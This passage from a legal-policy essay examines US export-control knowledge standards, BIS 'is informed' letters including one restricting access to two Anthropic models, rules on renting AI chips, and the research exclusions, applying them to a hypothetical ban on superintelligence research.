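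The two cases left open how probable a fact must be before awareness of it counts as knowledge. BIS repeatedly described Cadence as having "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability", but some of its employees plainly had positive knowledge, so the case did not test whether a company would be liable if its staff had only seen warning signs. BIS's order also refers to circumstances that "should have prompted further due diligence", which sounds closer to negligence than to awareness. A defendant with less incriminating emails might have challenged that phrase.

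Another question is whose knowledge counts as the company's. IBM's subsidiary might have tried to distinguish what its salespeople knew from what the company knew. Cadence's Chinese sales staff hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff in the US, so Cadence could have argued that it was a victim of their deception. It instead accepted responsibility for its employees' acts, and no judge had to decide how far that responsibility went.

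No reported court decision appears to have interpreted the "high probability" part of the EAR's definition, and contested cases of any kind are unusual. In one, the Singapore company Nordic Maritime fought charges over survey equipment and violations of the controls on Iran. Visual Compliance's *In the Matters of Nordic Maritime Pte. Ltd. and Morten Innhaug* reproduces the 2020 decision of the Commerce Department's under secretary, who found that the company had knowingly broken the rules and had made false statements to investigators. But he sent back the recommended penalty of $31.4 million because he considered it disproportionate in comparison with other BIS cases, according to Steptoe's *BIS Undersecretary Vacates Administrative Law Judge's $31 Million Civil Monetary Penalty* (2020). The department that brought the charges also issued the decision, which concerned trade with Iran rather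 than a weapons end use.

### How often the end-use rules are enforced

There also appears to be no published count of cases based purely on end use. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, reported that its investigations in fiscal year 1998 led to convictions of 13 individuals and four companies and about $11.5 million in criminal fines. It did not break these figures down by the rule violated. The fine on IBM's subsidiary alone would account for almost three-quarters of the total.

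In another case, Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, pleaded guilty to two felony charges over computers it exported to a Russian nuclear laboratory in 1996, the year of IBM's first shipment. BIS announced a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000, which also covered other violations.

In a more recent case, the electronics manufacturer TE Connectivity agreed in August 2024 to pay $5.8 million to settle 79 alleged violations. In BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), 74 of these concerned sales to organisations on the Entity List. Only the other five relied on an end-use rule, but they show how far such a rule can reach. They concerned ordinary wire, worth $34,508.60 in total, that TE had sold for use in Chinese drones. BIS did not identify the buyers. It relied on the missile rule's provision for drones of unknown range, and alleged that TE's salespeople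 in China had promoted its products for drones. Identifying the customer therefore helps but is not essential, at least in a settlement, if the seller's own marketing reveals the use.

In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to use the "high probability" standard in the wider definition of knowledge to bring more cases against companies and seek higher penalties, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Senate Staff Report Calls for High Probability Export Controls Enforcement*. The firm described Cadence as the first significant corporate settlement to rest expressly on the wider definition, after the smaller one with TE. Criminal cases remain harder to bring. A congressional report summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* found that BIS "struggles to get criminal prosecutions" because wilfulness must be proved,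 and it asked Congress to create a new standard.

Few end-use cases are known, and it is hard to say why. Companies may be obeying the rules or quietly turning down suspicious orders, or investigators may seldom find evidence as good as IBM's installation visit. Once BIS has identified a dangerous customer, it also has the easier option of adding that customer to the Entity List, after which it can penalise an unlicensed sale without proving what the seller knew about the end use.

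## Letters that supply the knowledge

Under a second trigger in the weapons rules, BIS can inform an exporter that it needs a licence. The requirement then applies even if the exporter knew of no prohibited use by its customer. BIS can give this notice privately, in an "is informed" letter, or publicly, by amending the regulations.

### From finding to licence requirement

Under the nuclear rule, BIS must first find an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an item in one of the prohibited activities or divert it to one. This is a looser test than the "high probability" standard for exporters. An official could reasonably call a one-in-ten chance of helping a bomb programme unacceptable, while an exporter aware of the same odds would probably not have "knowledge".

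Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) nuclear and missile rules, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give individual notice. The official can give notice orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. Each letter specifies what needs a licence, how to apply and what policy BIS will use to review applications, according to its guidance for companies and universities (BIS, 2024). A letter can restrict the activities of US persons as well as shipments of goods, so this power already covers some kinds of work.

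The requirement takes effect at once. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter has to stop them until it gets a licence. Ignoring a letter carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. An exporter who already knows that a customer is building a bomb cannot use the absence of a letter as a defence.

The government does not publish these letters, but they often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A recipient that disagrees can apply for a licence, which brings in the other agencies, or try to persuade BIS to withdraw the letter. Going to court is harder because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute that normally governs judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution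 or exceeded its powers.

### The Entity List as public notice

BIS's training slides present the Entity List as the public counterpart of the letter. To add an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to Tongele and colleagues, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on both additions and removals. Each entry gives the organisation's name, aliases and address, the items that need a licence, and the policy for reviewing applications.

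A letter binds only its recipient, so the customer can try a competitor who has not received one. A listing informs every exporter at once, including those BIS has never heard of. This would have helped against Iraq, which spread its purchases among many suppliers. But a listing also alerts the customer, who can start buying under another name, as the Chinese military university did with Cadence.

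BIS has recently used the list less. By July 2026 it had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that BIS has meanwhile been using letters more.

### Letters that only raise a red flag

BIS also sends milder messages, which do not in themselves require a licence. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes them as follows:

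| Message | What BIS tells the recipient | How the recipient should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Certain foreign companies may be diverting goods | Check any dealings with them for red flags |
| Project Guardian request | BIS is looking out for a particular buyer, or for inquiries about a particular item | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
| Red-flag letter | A customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before | Resolve the concern, drop the sale or apply for a licence |
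| "Is informed" letter | Specified transactions need a licence | Apply for a licence before going ahead |

The red-flag letter supplies knowledge most literally, because BIS equates it with notice of a high probability that a violation may occur, which closely follows the EAR's definition of knowledge. The recipient may still ship if it finds positive evidence that the customer has stopped breaking the rules, and it should record how it reached that conclusion. If it ships without resolving the concern, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor. The recipient of an "is informed" letter, however, needs a licence even if it is certain that the customer is harmless.

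### AI chips and chip-design software

BIS rarely used "is informed" letters before 2022, according to Lowenstein's *Trade Matters* (2022). On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 AI chips to China or Russia. *Trade Matters* linked this letter to the EAR's rule on military end uses. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, and three makers of chipmaking equipment also received letters. BIS later turned the restrictions into rules for the whole industry, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

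Nvidia responded to those rules by designing chips that came as close as possible to the new limits, including the H20, which it made mainly for China. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, was unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next (Nvidia, 2025).

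The following month BIS wrote to the three leading makers of chip-design software. Cadence and Siemens received letters dated 23 May, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Cadence's letter required a licence for design software and related technology if any party to the transaction was in China, according to the company's filing, as reported in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. The requirement therefore covered makers of consumer electronics as well as military laboratories. Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year while it assessed the letter's impact.

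BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought they looked more like a tactic to force progress in trade talks with Beijing. If so, they had little to do with how Chinese engineers would use the software, which is supposed to be the reason for an end-use control.

In April 2026 BIS used letters more narrowly, ordering several American toolmakers to stop certain shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Reuters reported that the restrictions covered the facilities that US officials believed would make China's most sophisticated chips and could cost the toolmakers billions of dollars in sales.

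### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

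*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

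The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter did not identify a military-intelligence use. The essay also questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sees only the model's answers and the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce could argue that foreign developers can train their own models on those answers, but the EAR do not usually treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

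A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The company Legion Legaltech had sued a week earlier, but because of the withdrawal, a court may never decide whether the original letter was lawful.

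### Speed, intelligence and certainty

Letters allow BIS to stop a dangerous shipment before it leaves, without spending months on a general rule. They also let it use information that an exporter could never find. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reported that Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, defended its letters and lists by saying they help exporters screen their customers. In the furnace case, a private letter could have stopped the sale without publicly accusing Iraq.

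The recipient also gains some certainty, because it no longer has to guess whether a few odd facts amount to a high probability. If the company ships anyway, prosecutors can produce the letter instead of piecing together what its salespeople knew from years of emails.

BIS can also put a public rule into force immediately, which weakens the argument that letters are needed for speed. On 19 November 2026 it published a rule on AI chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule took effect the same day and gave the public 60 days to comment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such a rule takes longer to draft than a letter, but every company can read it.

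### The due-process objection

Critics object that a letter can shut down part of a company's business without giving it the reasons or a chance to answer them. Six days after the Anthropic letter, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for its evidence and its criteria for lifting the restriction, and asked whether the company had first been given a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Sacks answered that the administration had asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, and that the letter was a last resort after the company refused.

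Secrecy makes such accounts hard to check. Officials have good reason to protect intelligence sources, but they could still publish the general standard they apply. The public could read the Anthropic letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Stock-market rules also make some letters public, though not always quickly. Nvidia disclosed the H20 restriction six days after learning of it, and Reuters' sources said major Chinese customers had still been expecting deliveries, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia says new US licence rule on H20 exports triggers US$5.5bn charge*.

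Letters can also distort competition. Synopsys received its letter only six days after its two main rivals, but Anthropic's competitors apparently received none, even though Anthropic said their models had similar capabilities. BIS can reduce the unfairness by writing to every known competitor or by following up with a general rule, as it did after 2022. Neither remedy helps much if BIS uses the letter as leverage in negotiations.

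Few people have to approve a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter as they would a licence application, and that the law did not require them to. He said the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the model's risks. S&P Global reported that he also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government. The power to stop specific dangerous exports had thus become a way to enforce a scheme that Congress had not made compulsory.

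These objections do not rule out letters for AI. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair statutory process. A legislature could let a regulator act immediately but require it to give the recipient its reasons and obtain a second agency's approval within days. The letter would expire unless an independent tribunal confirmed it. These safeguards would slow the regulator only slightly, and they would make letters harder to use for unrelated purposes.

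### What an AI regulator would have to know

Sending such a letter to the team with the cheaper training method would settle some of the questions that a knowledge rule leaves open. Once the company had received it, managers could not claim that only one engineer knew where the method was going. But the regulator would have to find out where the method was going before it could send the letter.

An AI regulator would have to know that a project existed before it could send a letter about it. BIS can learn about foreign buyers from trade data, intelligence and other exporters, but an unpublished training method may leave no trace outside the company. The regulator would probably need mandatory reports, inspections or whistleblowers to find out about it.

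The regulator would also need evidence that the method was likely to go into a superintelligence project, such as a plan to use it in a particular training run and some indication of that run's purpose. Without this, "unacceptable risk" could describe almost any work that makes training cheaper. The regulator would then have to judge how much the method would help and whether other developers already had it, since stopping one team would achieve little if its rivals were already using the method. The members of Congress asked Commerce similar questions about Anthropic, including whether models with freely available weights had the same capability.

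Finally, the regulator would have to describe what the team must stop doing. Commerce could name two Anthropic models, but a method under development may change every week. A letter about "more efficient reinforcement learning" would halt work on the coding assistant, and the team could avoid a letter about one algorithm by altering it slightly. The Hua Hong letters suggest that naming the destination would work better. The regulator could require a licence before the team supplied any training method to a specified project, without restricting work on the coding assistant.

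If the regulator had only a suspicion, it could send the equivalent of a red-flag letter. The team would then have to ask how the other project intended to use the team's method before handing it over, and could no longer claim it had no reason to ask.

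## The 2025 US statement on training AI models

In May 2025 BIS gave a whole industry a warning of this kind. It said that supplying or renting out computing power to train AI models for Chinese companies might need a licence under the catch-alls for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. This is probably the closest that US export law has come to a knowledge-based control on AI training. People choose most uses of a general-purpose model only after its developer has trained it, which was a problem for the BIS statement and would also be one for an AI catch-all.

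BIS (2025) published the policy statement on 13 May, the day it announced that it would not enforce a broader AI rule from the Biden administration. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses in certain countries. The statement is guidance on how BIS understood the existing requirements in part 744 of the EAR, so it could not create a new licence requirement.

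### Three ways of helping to train a model

The first activity in the statement is supplying chips. An exporter may need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) if the exporter knows that the provider will use them to train AI models "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in a listed country. The provider can be anywhere. A company that sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia therefore has to consider who the data centre's customers are.

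The second activity concerns chips that a provider already has. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use or end user within one country counts as a transfer, which can need a licence even if the item doesn't move. A data centre that lawfully bought its chips to serve local banks might need a licence before using them to train a model for a Chinese firm.

The third activity is help by US persons, for which BIS drew on the US-person support rule. A US person may need a licence for work they know "may assist" such training, even if it involves no American chips. This part of the statement is the closest to dual-purpose research, because an American consultant who made a Chinese company's training run cheaper would be assisting it.

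The listed countries are Macau and those in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China, Russia and Iran. The military-intelligence rule covers only some of them. Coverage depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company is still covered if it rents chips in another country.

BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List if they train models on behalf of parties in these countries and those models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. It could do this even if a company had not violated the EAR, and it would not have to show what the company knew. For a data centre that depends on American chips, a listing could be worse than a fine. A cautious foreign provider will therefore turn away more customers than the licence rules alone would require.

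### One condition or two

The statement is hard to apply because its parts seem to set different conditions. The sentence introducing the three activities limits them to cases where there is "knowledge" that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Each activity then has its own knowledge requirement, which concerns only training for a party headquartered in a listed country and does not mention weapons.

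On a strict reading, a cloud provider needs a licence only if it knows both that the customer is, for example, Chinese and that the model will serve a weapons programme or a military intelligence service. This reading fits the catch-all controls that BIS was interpreting, which do not depend on nationality alone. But the statement then adds little, since anyone who knew of a weapons use already needed a licence.

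On a broad reading, knowing about the training is enough. A boxed note in the statement supports this reading, because it lists training for these parties among the "activities that may trigger a BIS license requirement" and attaches no further condition. But this reading would leave the introductory sentence with no function, and it would mean that BIS had imposed a new licence requirement through guidance, without amending its regulations.

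Law firms have mostly looked for something in between. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* recommends that a company first ask whether its chips or support will help train a model for a customer located or headquartered in a listed country. If so, the company has a red flag and must look further. It should then ask whether, given that red flag, it knows that the model will have a weapons or military-intelligence use. The firm also warns that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

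Miller & Chevalier concluded in *Key Takeaways from BIS Announcements and Guidance* that BIS had "quietly" expanded the catch-alls. The firm thought the statement put cloud providers on notice that customers from these countries might be training models for weapons or military intelligence. In some cases, that might allow BIS to impute knowledge to a provider, or treat it as if it had known. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) goes further, saying that BIS's new guidance itself confers knowledge on exporters and can trigger a licence requirement for items that would otherwise not need one. In describing the likely enforcement against people who provide services, WilmerHale mentioned their knowledge of the training but not the weapons use.

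The strict reading has the better legal argument. BIS claimed only that access to chips has the "potential" to enable a prohibited use, which falls short of a high probability. Morrison Foerster concluded that BIS had used another document it published that day, on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, to confer its own knowledge on the industry. But that document concerned identifiable products, which BIS said had probably been made in violation of US rules. A general warning about Chinese customers gives a provider no comparable information about the particular customer it is dealing with.

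Companies still have good reason to follow the two-step approach. A provider that ignored a published warning would find it harder to deny consciously disregarding the risk, and no court appears to have ruled on what the statement requires.

### What a data centre knows on the day of rental

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a software company headquartered in Shenzhen for three months in June 2025. The customer plans to train a general language model, sell access to businesses and let anyone download the weights.

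On the day of the rental, the provider knows the customer's name and headquarters, the number of chips, the length of the contract and what the customer has told it about the model. It can also check the Entity List and ask who owns the customer. It therefore has positive knowledge that its chips will train a model for a Chinese company, the fact common to all three items in the statement.

The provider does not know whether a military intelligence service will use the model, and asking the customer may not help, because the customer may not know either. The customer might win its first army contract a year later, or an intelligence agency might download the model without telling anyone.

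BIS's red flags for AI chips are of limited use here. WilmerHale's examples include a buyer that gives only a residential address for a large order, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its customers are headquartered outside China. BIS also recommended checking whether a data centre had the infrastructure to run the chips it was ordering. Such checks can expose a front company, but a real software company training a general-purpose model would probably raise no red flag except the location of its headquarters.

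Under the EAR, knowledge can also concern future events, which makes the provider's position harder. The provider might well think it highly probable that some military intelligence service would eventually use a capable model that anyone could download. If that were enough, the provider would have knowledge of a prohibited use for almost any good open model, including a medical one containing a general language model. With the Ohio company's industrial pumps, the seller could at least ask which plant they were for, but a model can be copied, so a bank and an intelligence agency can use it at the same time.

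If a support engineer notices in the sixth week of the rental that the training data contain labelled satellite images of naval bases, the provider has a red flag to resolve. But if the provider has promised not to look at its customers' data, its staff would not normally see such evidence. BIS could call that promise self-blinding. The provider could answer that the promise protects every customer's trade secrets and has nothing to do with export controls.

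A ban on superintelligence would avoid part of this problem. It would target the system itself, so the provider would not have to foresee who would use it. But the provider would have to foresee what the system could do, and developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Before training starts, the provider is more likely to know how large the run will be and what the customer says it is trying to build.

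### A threshold for model weights

The Biden administration had tried a rule that required no such foresight. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule would also have greatly extended the licence requirements for AI chips.

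A developer can calculate whether a model exceeds this threshold. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds more. The Shenzhen company's three-month run would be far below it. If each of its 2,000 chips managed a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 6 × 10^24.

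This was a list-based control, so a developer did not have to predict anyone's intentions. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Suppose the team working on reinforcement learning found a way to halve the operations needed for a given level of ability. A model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations would then take 0.75 × 10^26 and fall outside the control, despite being equally capable. The threshold would also not have restricted the research that made this possible.

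The rule raised a narrower question about cloud providers' knowledge than the May statement did. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could be aiding and abetting a violation if its customer trained a controlled model and exported it illegally. In such cases, the provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. The customer can usually answer at the time of the rental, because the question is about its own plans and not those of everyone who may later use the model.

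The weight control had no practical effect. Chip companies, allied governments and members of Congress objected to the wider rule. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights only in November 2026. The catch-alls can still apply to unlisted weights, which brings back the problem that the threshold avoided.

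### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Eighteen months after the policy statement, BIS turned its concern about rented chips into a binding regulation. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence", and the term does not imply that a model surpasses humans.

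Unusually, BIS did not draft the rule itself. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites.

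A supplier is judged on what it knew at the time of the sale, but a data centre's customers can change. If a centre later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they risk future export restrictions.

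This rule applies whether or not anyone knows that the model will serve weapons or military intelligence. The provider needs to know who ultimately owns the customer and how much computing power it will get, and can find out both before signing the contract. The Malaysian data centre's 2,000 H100s come to about 31.6 million units, so the same rental would now need a licence even if the Shenzhen company only wanted a better translation model. If the company rented 500 chips and the centre had no other such customers, the rental would be below the threshold. BIS could then rely only on the older catch-alls, and the provider would again have to guess what the model was for.

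BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. This reverses the logic of a catch-all, because BIS treats large-scale computing for these companies as risky and exempts a use it considers safe. A law on superintelligence could similarly require a licence for every very large training run and exempt narrow systems such as weather models. The regulator would then need to check that developers used the exemption honestly, since chips used to train a recommender system can later train a language model.

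Lawyers dispute what the law was before November. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The firm concluded that until the new rule, US controls did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers in countries to which exporting the same chips required a licence. BIS, however, described the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls" and made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster called contestable. If Wiley Rein is right, the Malaysian provider broke no rule by renting out its chips in June 2025, unless it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

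Enforcement has not answered the question either, since no public case appears to have relied on the May 2025 statement. The main cases in Miller & Chevalier's review of the period to mid-2026 (Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch) all involved customers on the Entity List. Such a case may still come, because BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. The statement only interprets rules that remain in force, so BIS could make the same argument about a small rental today.

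Meanwhile, the US government has made it easier for American companies to sell some advanced chips directly to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from gaining remote access, a task much like the one the May statement gave cloud providers.

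In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary and would depend on providers noticing the misuse.

The November rule applies when someone supplies or reassigns chips, or the software and technology associated with them. It would not apply to a team that sent a Chinese company only a more compute-efficient method for reinforcement learning, even if the method doubled what the company could do with the chips it already had. The third activity in the May statement might cover this case, but only if the team's help counts as support and, on the strict reading, the team also knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

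## Why export law leaves most research alone

The EAR do not cover published information, or most research that scientists intend to publish. A team that wanted a Chinese company to have its training method could therefore avoid nearly all of these questions by posting the method online. This limit is sensible for a weapons rule, since a government can do little to keep foreign weapons scientists from reading a journal. It is harder to justify in a ban on superintelligence, because publishing a method gives it to every developer at once.

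### Published information

The first exclusion is section 734.7 of the EAR, *Published*. Under the current eCFR text, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, such as in a library or journal, at an open conference, or on a public website.

The exclusion also covers unpublished manuscripts, algorithms and datasets that researchers send to co-authors, editors or reviewers in any country, provided they intend the information to become public if the journal accepts it. An official guide in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gave the example of a scientist sending a foreign publisher a paper in a field where exports to every country except Canada needed a licence. The scientist did not need one, because the planned publication would make the results public.

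Published information is not subject to the EAR, so the catch-alls do not cover it. A physicist who posts an unclassified paper needs no licence under General Prohibition Five, even if they know that people in a foreign bomb programme will read it.

BIS has made two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Files for making certain firearms also stay under the EAR if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. Both exceptions cover files that a machine can use more or less directly, but a printed book of encryption code remains exempt. An AI law could draw a similar line between a paper that describes a training method and the weights of a finished model.

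### Fundamental research

The second exclusion, section 734.8, protects results before anyone has published them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Both companies and universities can do fundamental research, and according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the work can qualify even if no journal ever accepts the paper.

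Research loses its exclusion from export controls when someone decides to keep the results secret. It can also lose the exclusion when a sponsor gains control over publication, but a sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or read it to make sure that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets. Government-funded research can qualify too, but if the contract imposes specific security controls, such as a ban on foreign participants, the researchers must satisfy them and be free to publish. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so if a chipmaker lends a university controlled technology for an experiment, that technology stays controlled.

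Suppose the team with the cheaper reinforcement-learning method initially intends to present it at a conference. Its code and results are outside the EAR. In the fourth month the company decides to keep the method as a trade secret, and from that point the EAR apply to it. If the company changes its mind a year later and publishes, the EAR stop applying to it. The method's technical content and its value to anyone trying to build a superintelligence stay the same throughout.

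### Deemed exports

Technology can need an export licence without leaving the country. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents generally do not count as foreign persons. A release can be a conversation, an email, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works.

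Under export law, a Californian company that explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its own office has exported the design to China. The Commerce Department relied on the same idea when it wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence for the company's foreign staff.

Releasing technology to a foreign engineer in the United States, known as a deemed export, needs a licence only if exporting it to the engineer's country would. Most AI training methods are not on any control list, so a company can normally discuss them with foreign colleagues without one. It would need a licence if BIS had sent it a letter requiring one, or if a catch-all control applied, for instance because the company knew the engineer was collecting the method for a weapons programme.

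### Paid work that ends in a paper

The two exclusions remove "information and software" from the EAR, but the US-person support rule controls activities. Section 734.5 separately brings US persons' support for weapons programmes and certain military-intelligence bodies under the EAR.

The current eCFR text exempts published information and fundamental research from the part of the rule that covers chipmaking in China and other arms-embargoed countries, but not from the part on weapons and military intelligence. As worded, the rule can therefore still apply to someone whose results are public. If a foreign missile programme hired an American to solve a problem in fluid dynamics and let her publish the solution, she would need a licence for the job even though she could post the paper freely.

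The rule is much less likely to apply to a professor in Ohio who publishes a paper that missile engineers happen to find useful. Most of the examples in the rule are commercial acts such as financing, storing and transporting goods, and BIS has a longstanding policy of leaving published and fundamental research alone. But BIS has never added that policy to the rule's text and could change it. Read very literally, the text would cover the professor's university post as "employment" that "may assist or benefit" the missile programme.

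### Roth and the military drones

Governments have sometimes applied export controls to researchers. The three disputes discussed here all concerned technology on a control list, so they do not settle how far a catch-all control could extend.

The first led to a prison sentence. John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, consulted on a US Air Force project to steer small military drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to alter airflow. The Arms Export Control Act requires a licence to export technical data about anything on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. As with deemed exports, sharing the data with foreigners inside the country counts as exporting it.

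According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was controlled, but proposed a Chinese graduate student as one of his assistants. The student at first had no access to the controlled data, but he eventually got access to weekly reports. Roth then planned to replace him with an Iranian student. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data were controlled and that he must not take them abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed report and more files on a flash drive and a laptop. Nobody opened the files there, but Roth had the Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

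A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 illegal exports, and he received a four-year sentence, according to the Justice Department. He had told the university's officer that the subject of the research was in the public domain. On appeal he argued that the data were not yet military, because the project would first test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft. The court disagreed, holding that the controls covered every stage of a project whose final objective was a military drone. It also held that, to be guilty, Roth had to know only that the exports were unlawful, not that the data were on the Munitions List.

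An AI company might similarly say that it had tested a method only on small, harmless models. Under the reasoning in Roth's case, a court would look at the project's ultimate purpose. But the Air Force had written the purpose of Roth's project into a contract, while an AI company's plans might cover only its next coding assistant.

### Fouchier and the influenza paper

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best laboratory model for influenza in humans. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but so far they had caught it from birds, not from each other. Fouchier was openly trying to publish the study, and the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details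 of it and a similar one.

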